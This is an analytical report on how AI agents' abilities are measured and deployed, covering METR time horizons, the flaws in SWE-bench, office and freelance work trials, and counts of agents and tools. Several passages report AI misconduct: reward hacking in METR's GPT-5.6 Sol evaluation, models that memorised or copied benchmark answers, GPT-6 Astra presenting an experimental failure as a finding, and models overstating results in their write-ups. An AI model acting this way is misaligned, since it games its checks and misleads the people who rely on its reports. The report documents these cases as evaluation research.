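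Other arguments suggest that horizons are too short. METR averages only the successful human attempts. If two testers finish a task in four and six hours and a third gives up after eight, METR records the geometric mean of the first two, 4.9 hours, although a typical tester needs longer. Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, which shortens the measured horizon of any agent that can do them. A 50% success rate is also a demanding standard for humans. METR's testers succeeded in only about half of their attempts on the longer collections of tasks, and presumably did worse on the longest tasks, so an agent that passes half of the longest tasks may already be doing better than the people METR hired. However, testers can abandon tasks that employees would have to finish, so the testers' success rate probably understates how well a company's own staff would do.

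Cotra notes that by early 2026, agents working outside the test suite had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game to a new platform, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but far beyond what you would expect from a twelve-hour horizon. Cotra attributes this to the jobs being extremely well specified, and she thinks the horizon for such work had already passed 100 hours.

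Cotra also doubts that very long tasks are hard in a different way from shorter ones. People can't usefully split up the work of debugging one failing test, but they can divide a month of work much more easily, and they can nearly always divide a project of several years. If large projects are just collections of tasks that take a week or two, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work could keep going on a project of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project rely on a shared understanding that isn't in the written plan. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months.

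These arguments apply to different kinds of work, so they don't cancel out. The published horizon overstates what agents can do when fixing a bug in code that a company's own developers know well, but it may understate what they can do on a large job with a complete specification and an automatic check.

Counting the tasks a model solved doesn't depend on the curve. According to Cotra, METR's suite contained 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a human more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, but only four reliably.

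### When an agent cheats

It can also be hard to decide whether an attempt should count as a pass or a failure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more reward hacking, or cheating, than in any public model it had previously run in its standard scaffold. Counting these attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

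The highest figure is 24 times the lowest. At 131 days per doubling, one scoring rule therefore accounts for a difference equal to about 20 months of progress. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. In this case, METR was using the trend to help interpret a measurement that should have been evidence about the trend.

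Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a buyer, who wants the work done and not just a passing score. But it may make the model look less capable than it is, since an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut might have been able to do the task without it. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR conducted the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published text, but it reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

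### SWE-bench and its successors

SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, has no data on how long people take to solve its problems. The problems come from GitHub, where users of open-source software report bugs and volunteers submit fixes. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem pairs a bug report from one of 12 Python projects with the fix that resolved it. The agent gets the report and the code as it was before the fix. It must then pass all of the hidden tests, which check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works.

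Some of the original tests rejected correct fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems, with three experts per problem, and kept 500. Scores on this set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models. The set is realistic, but Epoch AI finds that it mostly tests simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects.

In early 2025 the best models solved 40 to 52% of the problems. The record then rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. To find out whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In one, the hidden tests require a function named exactly "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions. In another, the original pull request fixed three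 bugs and the tests check all three, but the agent is told about only one.

The same audit found that answers had leaked into training data. SWE-bench's problems and solutions are public, and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other companies to do the same.

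Scores kept rising anyway, and by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5%, according to a table in R&D World (2026). That score is hard to take at face value. OpenAI's audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. A model that scores 95.5% fails only 22 or 23 problems, so it must pass at least 59 of the 82 that OpenAI called extremely difficult or impossible. It could have guessed some of the missing requirements from the surrounding code or remembered the answers, and the score alone doesn't show which.

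OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. This benchmark, from the company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents with human supervision found faults in 200 tasks, and human engineers found faults in 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, less than five months after making it.

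The flaws in SWE-Bench Pro can lower or raise scores. Overly strict tests and vague instructions fail agents that did nothing wrong, while tests that check too little let incomplete fixes pass. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% must include at least ten percentage points from broken tasks.

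Better coding agents surely account for much of the rise in scores on both benchmarks, since agents have also improved rapidly on METR's tasks, which are mostly private. But near the top of the scale, a gain of a few points on either benchmark is now almost useless as evidence that agents have improved.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A fix could pass perfect tests, with no leaked answers, and still be one that nobody wants. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They accepted each one or requested changes, and gave a reason, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

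Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR used this rate as the baseline, so a model whose pull requests are accepted 34% of the time scores 34/68, or 50%. On this adjusted scale, models scored on average 24 percentage points lower than on the automatic tests. Roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests would not have been merged.

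The complaints included poor style, breaking other code in the project, and not solving the problem. Claude 4 Opus had hardly more pull requests accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected ones were only badly written rather than failing the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality.

METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the old human fixes, which would have raised the baseline and made the agents look worse. But METR told the reviewers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The study also found tentative evidence that acceptance by maintainers was rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was smaller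 and not statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

The size of the gap in 2025 is therefore much better established than its trend, and the study has nothing on the models of 2026. Senior SWE-Bench, a newer test from Snorkel, gives some idea of how those models do. It reports a basic solve rate as well as a "tasteful" one that also takes account of code quality and design. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives these results for July:

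| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on test results alone but last once quality counts too. Even Fable 5 loses more than a third of its successes when quality is included. METR's maintainers had also found GPT-5 weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. So a company that chose an agent by test results alone could easily have picked the wrong one.

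Some newer benchmarks test whether agents can build whole applications. In Vibe Code Bench, an agent has up to five hours to build a web application from a short description, and software then tests its functions. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that nine recent models scored between 86% and 92% in October 2026. These scores are averages over individual functions, so a score of 90% does not mean that 90% of the applications work completely. The scores also don't measure security or whether anyone could maintain the code.

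### Forecasts against results

A trend is more convincing if it predicts results that nobody has seen yet. When Cotra made her forecast in January 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours because progress seemed to have sped up. After Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

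The figure of about 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra in November lies between Cotra's first median forecast and her revised guess. Going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, while her first median required 2.3 and her revised guess at least 4.3. The first forecast was therefore too low, though the result is within its stated range, and the revised guess looks too high with a few weeks of the year left. The comparison is a little unfair to the revised guess, which was about tasks like those in METR's old suite and not the open-ended ones added in November.

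In a more systematic check, Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to only the leading models of 2023 and 2024 and compared it with the eight leading models that METR measured afterwards. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, and the median was 3.6 times the prediction. Errors in the human times might explain part of this gap, since they inflate the newest models' horizons most. But even if the horizons were cut by 60%, the largest reduction for such errors that METR could not rule out, the median would still be 1.4 times the prediction.

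The same paper, published in October 2026 with METR data that ended in April, extrapolates two trends. The trend since 2023 reaches tasks that take a person a working week in December 2026, and the slower trend since 2019 reaches them in November 2027. GPT-6 Astra's result fits the faster trend almost to the month, although it comes from a different set of tasks. If the faster trend continues, by about September 2027 agents will have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person a working month, with a range from April 2027 to February 2028. That range reflects only which models are in the sample, not the uncertainty in METR's tasks. For an 80% chance of success on a month-long task, the faster trend gives September 2028 and the slower one gives August 2030.

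## Trials on real and open-ended work

The forecasts that agents will complete month-long tasks in 2027 or 2028 are based on programming work that software can score. No program can tell whether a drawing suits a client or a research plan is worth its cost, so someone who knows the work has to decide. Since 2025, several research groups have tested AI with such people as judges, and the best results range from about 85% in one trial to zero in another. GPT-5.5 alone did very well on one set of office tasks but failed three quarters of another.

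### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. The projects span 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, game development, product design and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. A project counts as automated if a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

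When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240, and GPT-5 passed on 1.7%. Many of the failures fell well short of passing. The most common problem was work below professional quality (45.6%), followed by incomplete or malformed files (35.7%), such as a video far shorter than the client had ordered.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record had risen in thirteen months from 6 of 240 projects to the equivalent of 99.

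The gap between 21% and 41.3% is surprisingly large, since Fable 5.2 is only five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about four months of progress. A likely reason is that a client rejects a project if any important part of it is wrong. Suppose a project has ten parts and an agent's chances of getting each one right are independent. Raising its success rate on each part from 86% to 92% then raises the share of flawless projects from 22% to 43%. Scores on such a test can stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly, even if agents improve steadily.

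A client who delegates still has to find out which projects failed. If the check catches every error, the earlier formula implies that delegating saves time whenever the request and the check together take less than p × W, where p is the success rate and W is the time the work takes by hand. For an 11.5-hour project, that limit was 17 minutes at a success rate of 2.5%. At 41.3% it is 4 hours 45 minutes, which leaves time for a careful review, so an agent can be worth using even if it fails more often than it succeeds.

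Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require teamwork or conversations with the client, so the score covers only freelance work that someone could do alone from a written brief. This is probably the easiest freelance work to hand to an agent.

### Office work with two different pass marks

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval (Patwardhan et al., 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan. Another professional in the same occupation compares the AI's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's version wins or ties.

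The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Taken literally, GPT-5.5 did at least as well as an experienced professional on more than four tasks in five. But a win only means that a judge preferred one document to another, and both might need more work before anyone could use them. Two experts judging the same pair also agreed only 71% of the time.

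The same model did far worse on a benchmark from the Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence at UC Berkeley. The benchmark has 1,490 assignments gathered from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. They would take a person hours to weeks, and include preparing a legal filing, building a financial model and designing a manufacturing part. An agent passes only if it delivers a complete and correct product, so a single missing file means failure.

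GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 26.2% of these assignments. On the hardest group, which requires an agent to keep track of many steps over a long stretch of work, it passed 8.6%, compared with an average of 2.6% for all the systems. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 failed all of the hardest assignments. More computing power did not solve the problem. PYMNTS reports that one configuration used $630 worth of computing power and succeeded only 2.9% of the time.

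Part of the gap between 84.9% and 26.2% must come from the assignments, since many of the Berkeley ones are longer. The pass marks also differ. GDPval only requires the AI to match a professional's work, which might itself fail a strict check for completeness. The Berkeley result is more useful to a manager deciding whether to send out a document unread, while GDPval is more useful to someone deciding whether to start from an AI's draft or a colleague's. Both scores are for a model from April 2026, and the freelance index suggests that newer models would do much better on the Berkeley assignments.

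### The MIT study of 6,000 text tasks

Matthias Mertens and eight colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech used a lower standard and tested far more tasks. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET and asked workers with relevant expertise to rate AI models' responses. The workers judged whether each response, without edits, was minimally sufficient, average or better than average. Murray reports in *How will AI automation hit* that the study collected more than 60,000 ratings.

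The models did a minimally sufficient job on roughly 50% to 75% of the tasks. Success rates ranged from below 50% for legal tasks to more than 70% for tasks in installation, maintenance and repair. The second figure covers only the text-based tasks in those occupations, not the physical work.

Mertens warns against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that AI can or should automate today. The models got all the information they needed, but at work that information may be incomplete, hard to gather or legally restricted. "Minimally sufficient" is also a low standard for a document that a court or a customer will see.

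The study also found slower progress than METR did. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from 60% to over 70%. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, and that success on most text tasks could reach 88% to 97% by 2030. They call that projection an upper bound because it assumes AI keeps improving at its recent pace. At that pace, cutting the failure rate from 30% to 1% would take about five halvings, or 11 to 14 years, so work that requires a 99% success rate would not be reliably automated until the late 2030s. However, the data end in 2025, before the large gains on the freelance index.

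### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

A company testing AI on its own work knows exactly what it would accept, which outside researchers rarely do. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over several of his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. Epoch ran a larger trial in October, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each of six models got its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

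Epoch graded the results against a list of requirements for each task, based on the standards it applies to its own staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). If a human had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions.

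The models averaged 65%, but they could have been less than 65% of the way to automation if they met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only about once in 75 attempts.

Hong and colleagues give examples of what went wrong. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader of the final report might well have believed it, because the mistake was in the experiment and not in the writing. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but crammed so much information into a chart that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The models could suggest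 promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

In November, Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch's work, and again none met the employee standard. The test was harsher than one with a fixed list of tasks, because Epoch had removed the task of making a basic chart. It did so because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a company drops each task from the test once AI can do it, the models will keep failing the test while they do more of the company's work.

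### Designing tests, weighing arguments and doing research

Judging a new research idea takes much longer than judging whether a chart is too cluttered, and experts may still disagree at the end. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added some work that is hard to judge in this way. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments.

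METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. METR's ratings for designing evaluations still improved over the year, from "clearly below the bar" for earlier models to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Opus 5.5. Apparently, an evaluation can reach that bar without being one METR would want to use. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish. The ratings come from a few experts with their own tastes, and they have no common scale comparable to human working time.

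In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a method for training AI and compared the results with a recent human invention that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they could have invented it.

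In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by using two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and those researchers may have preferred their own approach. Still, the study separates the ability to do the engineering from the ability to produce research that experts in the subject would accept, whereas programming tests usually combine the two.

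### Why the results are so far apart

The table orders the trials roughly from the most lenient to the most demanding. The best results come from models released at different times, so only the two scores for GPT-5.5 are directly comparable.

| Trial | What the AI gets | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT study | All the information needed | Minimally sufficient text without edits | Roughly 50% to 75% of tasks |
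| GDPval | A request, often with reference files | An expert rates it as good as a professional's work or better | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files | A client would accept it as equal to the freelancer's work | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Berkeley assignments | A professional's assignment | Complete and correct, with no partial credit | 26.2% (GPT-5.5) |
| Epoch's work tasks | A new employee's context and accounts | Every requirement for staff | No model met the standard |
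| METR's evaluation design | A request for a new evaluation | METR's staff find it useful | None |

Missing context can make an easy task hard. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the background from GDPval's requests, GPT-5 did worse because it had to work out what the professional wanted. Epoch deliberately included this difficulty in its trial, since a new employee also has to find files and learn the house style from examples. But none of these trials reproduces the merger example of Barres and colleagues, in which the answer depends on former employees and contradictory documents.

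The form of the output also matters. The output in the MIT study is text, which language models handle best. Freelance projects can call for animations, floor plans or working games, and an agent has to inspect its work to catch errors such as a door that opens into a wall.

Success rates also fall more slowly with task length on text tasks than on METR's tasks. Mertens and colleagues found that when a task takes ten times as long, the success rate falls by only six to seven percentage points. On METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, it falls from 81% for one-hour tasks to 53% for ten-hour tasks. An error early in a program can break everything built on it, whereas a report with one weak paragraph may still be minimally sufficient. If the pattern in the Mertens study continued, success would fall from 70% at an hour and a half to 50% only for tasks about a thousand times as long, or most of a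 working year. GPT-5, from the same period, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tasks. The extrapolation goes far beyond the data, but it shows that a time horizon depends on the type of work and the pass mark as well as on the model.

Automatic checking helps AI in two ways. An agent that can run a test finds its own mistakes before anyone else sees them, as with the login bug. AI companies can also use such tests in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that has a model make many attempts and strengthens the behaviour that scores well. A chart or a research plan produces no error message and is expensive to score.

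But agents can still do poorly on work whose results can be checked. Researchers can measure how much a training method improves a model, yet GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 achieved only a small part of the human method's gain. Each measurement requires an expensive experiment, so an agent cannot try thousands of ideas and keep the best. It needs good judgment about which few to try.

### Whether gains in coding carry over

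Many forecasts assume that what happens in programming will soon happen in other office work. The freelance index allows a rough test of this assumption. If freelance projects were like METR's tasks, an agent's time horizon would predict how many it could complete. The table treats every project as an 11.5-hour task and uses the slope of the Opus 4.6 curve for both models.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted success on freelance projects | Actual success |
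|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 28% | 1.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | 68% | about 21% |

The prediction was about 16 times too high for GPT-5 and about three times too high for GPT-6 Astra. An agent's time horizon on programming tasks is therefore a bad guide to how much freelance work it can do, but agents' performance on freelance work has been catching up. Their performance on GDPval has also been catching up, though less dramatically, with scores rising by 37 percentage points in about seven months.

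Agents have also improved at using a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task in simulations, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at about 75 minutes. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models now win over 90% of their games of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, at its basic difficulty, whereas half a year earlier they had trouble winning. The models also did reasonably well at its 2026 sequel, which they knew less about, so memory of the older game cannot explain all of their success.

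Better coding may not have caused these gains, because AI companies can also train models directly on spreadsheets, forms and games. Progress in several fields at once would then reflect several training efforts. Forecasts depend on which explanation is right. If coding skill carries over to other fields by itself, AI should improve even at work that nobody trains it to do, but if every field needs its own training, progress will depend on where companies can find good tasks and a reliable way to score them.

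The evidence favours a mixture of the two. Epoch AI examined several measures of AI progress and found a recent acceleration on three of them, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies had targeted both fields, and software can check the answers in both. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine learning test that models took without external tools. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that setup. However, the older data for the test cover only about a year, so Epoch could have missed an acceleration.

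Model rankings also change from field to field. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on the software engineering index, three points behind Fable 5.1. Its successor shows the same pattern on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. This suggests that coding skill is not the main thing that determines performance in other fields.

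Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, and they criticize GDPval's method of choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their choice makes sense for comparing the newest models, but GDPval's approach is better for estimating how much of all work AI could do, because a test without government or real estate leaves out much of what people are paid to do.

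AI research poses the biggest problem for the idea that coding gains carry over to other work, since it consists largely of writing and running code. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds on its own internal work. The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues had no trouble with the engineering but still failed as researchers. Whether work has a clear goal or requires someone to choose one therefore seems to matter more than which occupation it belongs to. Better coding agents are a good reason to expect better spreadsheets and data tools soon, but a much weaker reason to expect sound decisions about which analysis a company should run.

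## Counting the agents in use

AI agents opened about 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Nobody knows how many agents did this work. The number of pull requests doesn't show it, because one agent can open hundreds and several agents can work on the same one. Other organisations count the tools that agents can use, the agents that the world's AI chips could run, or the companies that say they have agents. The results range from about 700,000 to nearly two billion, mostly because they measure different things.

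### What counts as one agent

A "deployed agent" can mean a product, such as Codex or Claude Code, a configured assistant, which is a product with its own instructions, tools and access rights, or a running process, which is one loop working on a single request. That process may start subagents, each of which may exist for only a few minutes.

Suppose the company that runs the online shop buys one agent product. Its staff configure it as 40 different assistants, including one that fixes bugs, one that finds security holes and one that drafts replies to refund requests. In a month they start 2,500 sessions. Each session runs a main agent and three subagents, which makes 10,000 processes, and the average process lasts 12 minutes.

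| What the company counts | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| Products | 1 |
| Configured assistants | 40 |
| Processes started in a month, including subagents | 10,000 |
| Processes running at an average moment | about 3 |

The last figure is 2,000 hours of running time divided by the 720 hours in a month. All four answers are true. The person who pays for the licence would say 1, the person responsible for security would say 40 because each assistant has its own access rights, and the person writing the press release would probably say 10,000.

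Some of these numbers can grow without any more work getting done. If the next version of the software splits each request among 11 subagents instead of three, the monthly count triples to 30,000, even though the staff make the same requests as before. New products make it even harder to decide what counts as one agent. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, describes a GitHub system that picks a different AI model, or a mix of models, for each step of a coding task. A single session can also move between an app, a code editor, the command line and the web, so anyone who counts agents separately in each place could count it four times.

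Running time is somewhat harder to inflate. The company's 2,000 hours equal 250 agent-workdays of eight hours each, a unit that also suits OpenAI's data on its own staff. But a slower agent takes more agent-workdays to do the same job. User counts, which OpenAI publishes for Codex, avoid that problem but don't show whether a user runs one agent or fifty.

### Pull requests on GitHub

The best public record of what agents do comes from GitHub, whose latest annual report on its platform, *Octoverse* (2026), covers the 12 months to 30 September. EconoTimes reports that agents started 17% of all pull requests in March and more than 40% in September. The number of pull requests started by agents rose about sixfold in those six months, doubling every 2.3 months. GitHub saw activity pick up around June and mentions better models, better tools and the spread of agents that run in the cloud, but doesn't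 say how much each contributed.

Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, explains that a pull request counts as agent-started if a detectable agent wrote its first draft, even if a developer rewrote most of it afterwards. A developer who copies an agent's code into a pull request by hand may leave nothing to detect, so GitHub treats its figure as a minimum. If more agents began to leave recognizable marks between March and September, part of the sixfold rise comes from better detection.

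Most of the pull requests that agents opened seem to have come on top of what people were already submitting. Agents opened about 110 million in September and a sixth as many, about 18 million, in March. If those 18 million were 17% of the March total, GitHub had about 108 million pull requests that month, nearly as many as agents alone opened in September. Roughly 90 million of the March pull requests had no detected agent. At a 40% agent share, the September total would be 275 million, of which 165 million had no detected agent. These last two figures are a little too high, because the share was "more than" 40%, but pull requests without a detected agent clearly grew as well, perhaps by half or more. Some of that growth may come from agents that GitHub missed, from developers who write faster with AI help, or from older kinds of automation.

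The figures also don't measure how much of the agents' work was good. Jay Parikh, an executive at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, told the company's conference that the output that matters is completed work, not more code. GitHub counted 1.3 billion merged pull requests over the year, or 3.5 million a day. In September agents were opening about 3.7 million a day, but neither EconoTimes nor Rojas gives the share that were merged. That share matters because the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed the automatic tests. According to Rojas, 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of others, which can give reviewers more to check.

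Commits, the saved changes that make up a pull request, are an even weaker measure of finished work, because an agent can save after every small step. GitHub's engineers counted 7.38 billion commits in September, more than five times as many as a year earlier. New projects that contain a configuration file for an agent average eight times as many commits as new projects without one. GitHub presents this only as a correlation. People who set up an agent probably already have bigger plans for their project.

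Outsiders can check some of this. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) covers a million open-source repositories, where the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. The number of these pull requests grew sixfold between September and March, the same pace that GitHub found for the following half-year. AI World also found that the ratio of rejected to accepted contributions fell, so submissions do not seem to be getting worse as their number grows.

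The level is much harder to confirm. The tracking site Amplifying counts pull requests that carry an agent's mark. Since May 2026, it has counted an average of about 90,500 per weekday from Claude Code and 28,200 from Codex. The six products it compares add up to about 138,000, while GitHub's September figure works out to 26 times that. Private repositories, which outsiders cannot see, probably account for much of the gap, and unmarked agents for some of the rest. Amplifying's total falls by only 2.1% at weekends, which fits badly with its description of coding agents as "mostly a workday tool". Claude Code is slightly busier at weekends, and only GitHub's own Copilot agent shows a substantial drop, of 22%.

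### Tools that agents can call

An agent can only act through tools, so another approach is to count the tools. Many developers publish tools using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to other software. Each developer writes a server that offers a set of tools with a short description of each. A calendar server, for instance, might have one tool that lists appointments and another that creates them.

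*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, is the largest open survey of such tools. In May 2026, Cohere's researchers collected 123,069 server listings from seven public directories, removed duplicates, and found 696,291 tools. They matched each tool to the most similar task statement in O\*NET, the US database of work tasks, and asked a language model whether the tool carries out that task from start to finish. They did not count a tool as doing so if it only informs a person or handles one step of a process.

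Only about 18,000 of the tools, or 2.6%, passed. They cover 1,380 task statements, about 15% of those that software could perform and about 7% of all those in O\*NET. Coverage varies widely by occupation. Graphic designers have tools for 11 of their 15 software-performable tasks, and more than a thousand tools match just one of their task statements, which is about using software to generate new images. Of the 923 occupations, 419 have no tools.

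The true share could be higher or lower than 2.6%. Cohere considers this figure a minimum because companies also build tools for their own systems and never publish them, and many of these probably handle the kind of back-office work that O\*NET describes. But the language model judged the published tools by their developers' descriptions, which can overstate what the tools do.

The bigger difficulty is that agents combine tools, so they may be able to do a lot even when the match rate is low. The agent that fixed the login bug used one tool to search files, another to edit them and another to run the tests. All three would fail Cohere's test because none of them fixes bugs by itself, yet the agent did the whole repair. Cohere sorted the unmatched tools that describe some kind of work into 1,136 categories. In 693 of them, the tools do parts of familiar tasks. Another 411 span several recorded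 tasks, such as collecting, organizing and analyzing meeting transcripts. Only 35 describe new kinds of work, mostly related to agents themselves, such as assessing whether an agent is trustworthy.

The survey is more informative about where developers are building. Across 178 occupations, the coverage of tools has a correlation of 0.54 with a widely used set of ratings of exposure to AI, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none. In a comparison of 65 occupations, developers had built tools where experts thought AI was capable, regardless of what workers wanted to hand over. The exposure ratings did not help predict which part of a job the tools would reach. In computing and healthcare, tools tend to reach the more specialized tasks and leave the routine ones to people, while in legal, production and sales work they tend to do the reverse. The healthcare result is based on only five occupations.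 Cohere suggests that specialized work is easier to automate when experts already do it in software.

These figures don't show growth. Cohere found about four times as many tools as an earlier survey by Stein (2026), which found 177,436 on 19,388 servers. But Stein searched GitHub and one registry, while Cohere searched seven directories, so an unknown part of the difference comes from looking in more places. A directory can also list a tool that no agent has ever called. Repeating Cohere's search in the same directories next year would give a usable growth rate for the supply of tools, but not for their use.

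### How many agents the hardware could run

Every running agent needs a share of an AI chip, so the supply of chips limits how many agents can run. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The number of agents that AI chips could run has grown faster, rising 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

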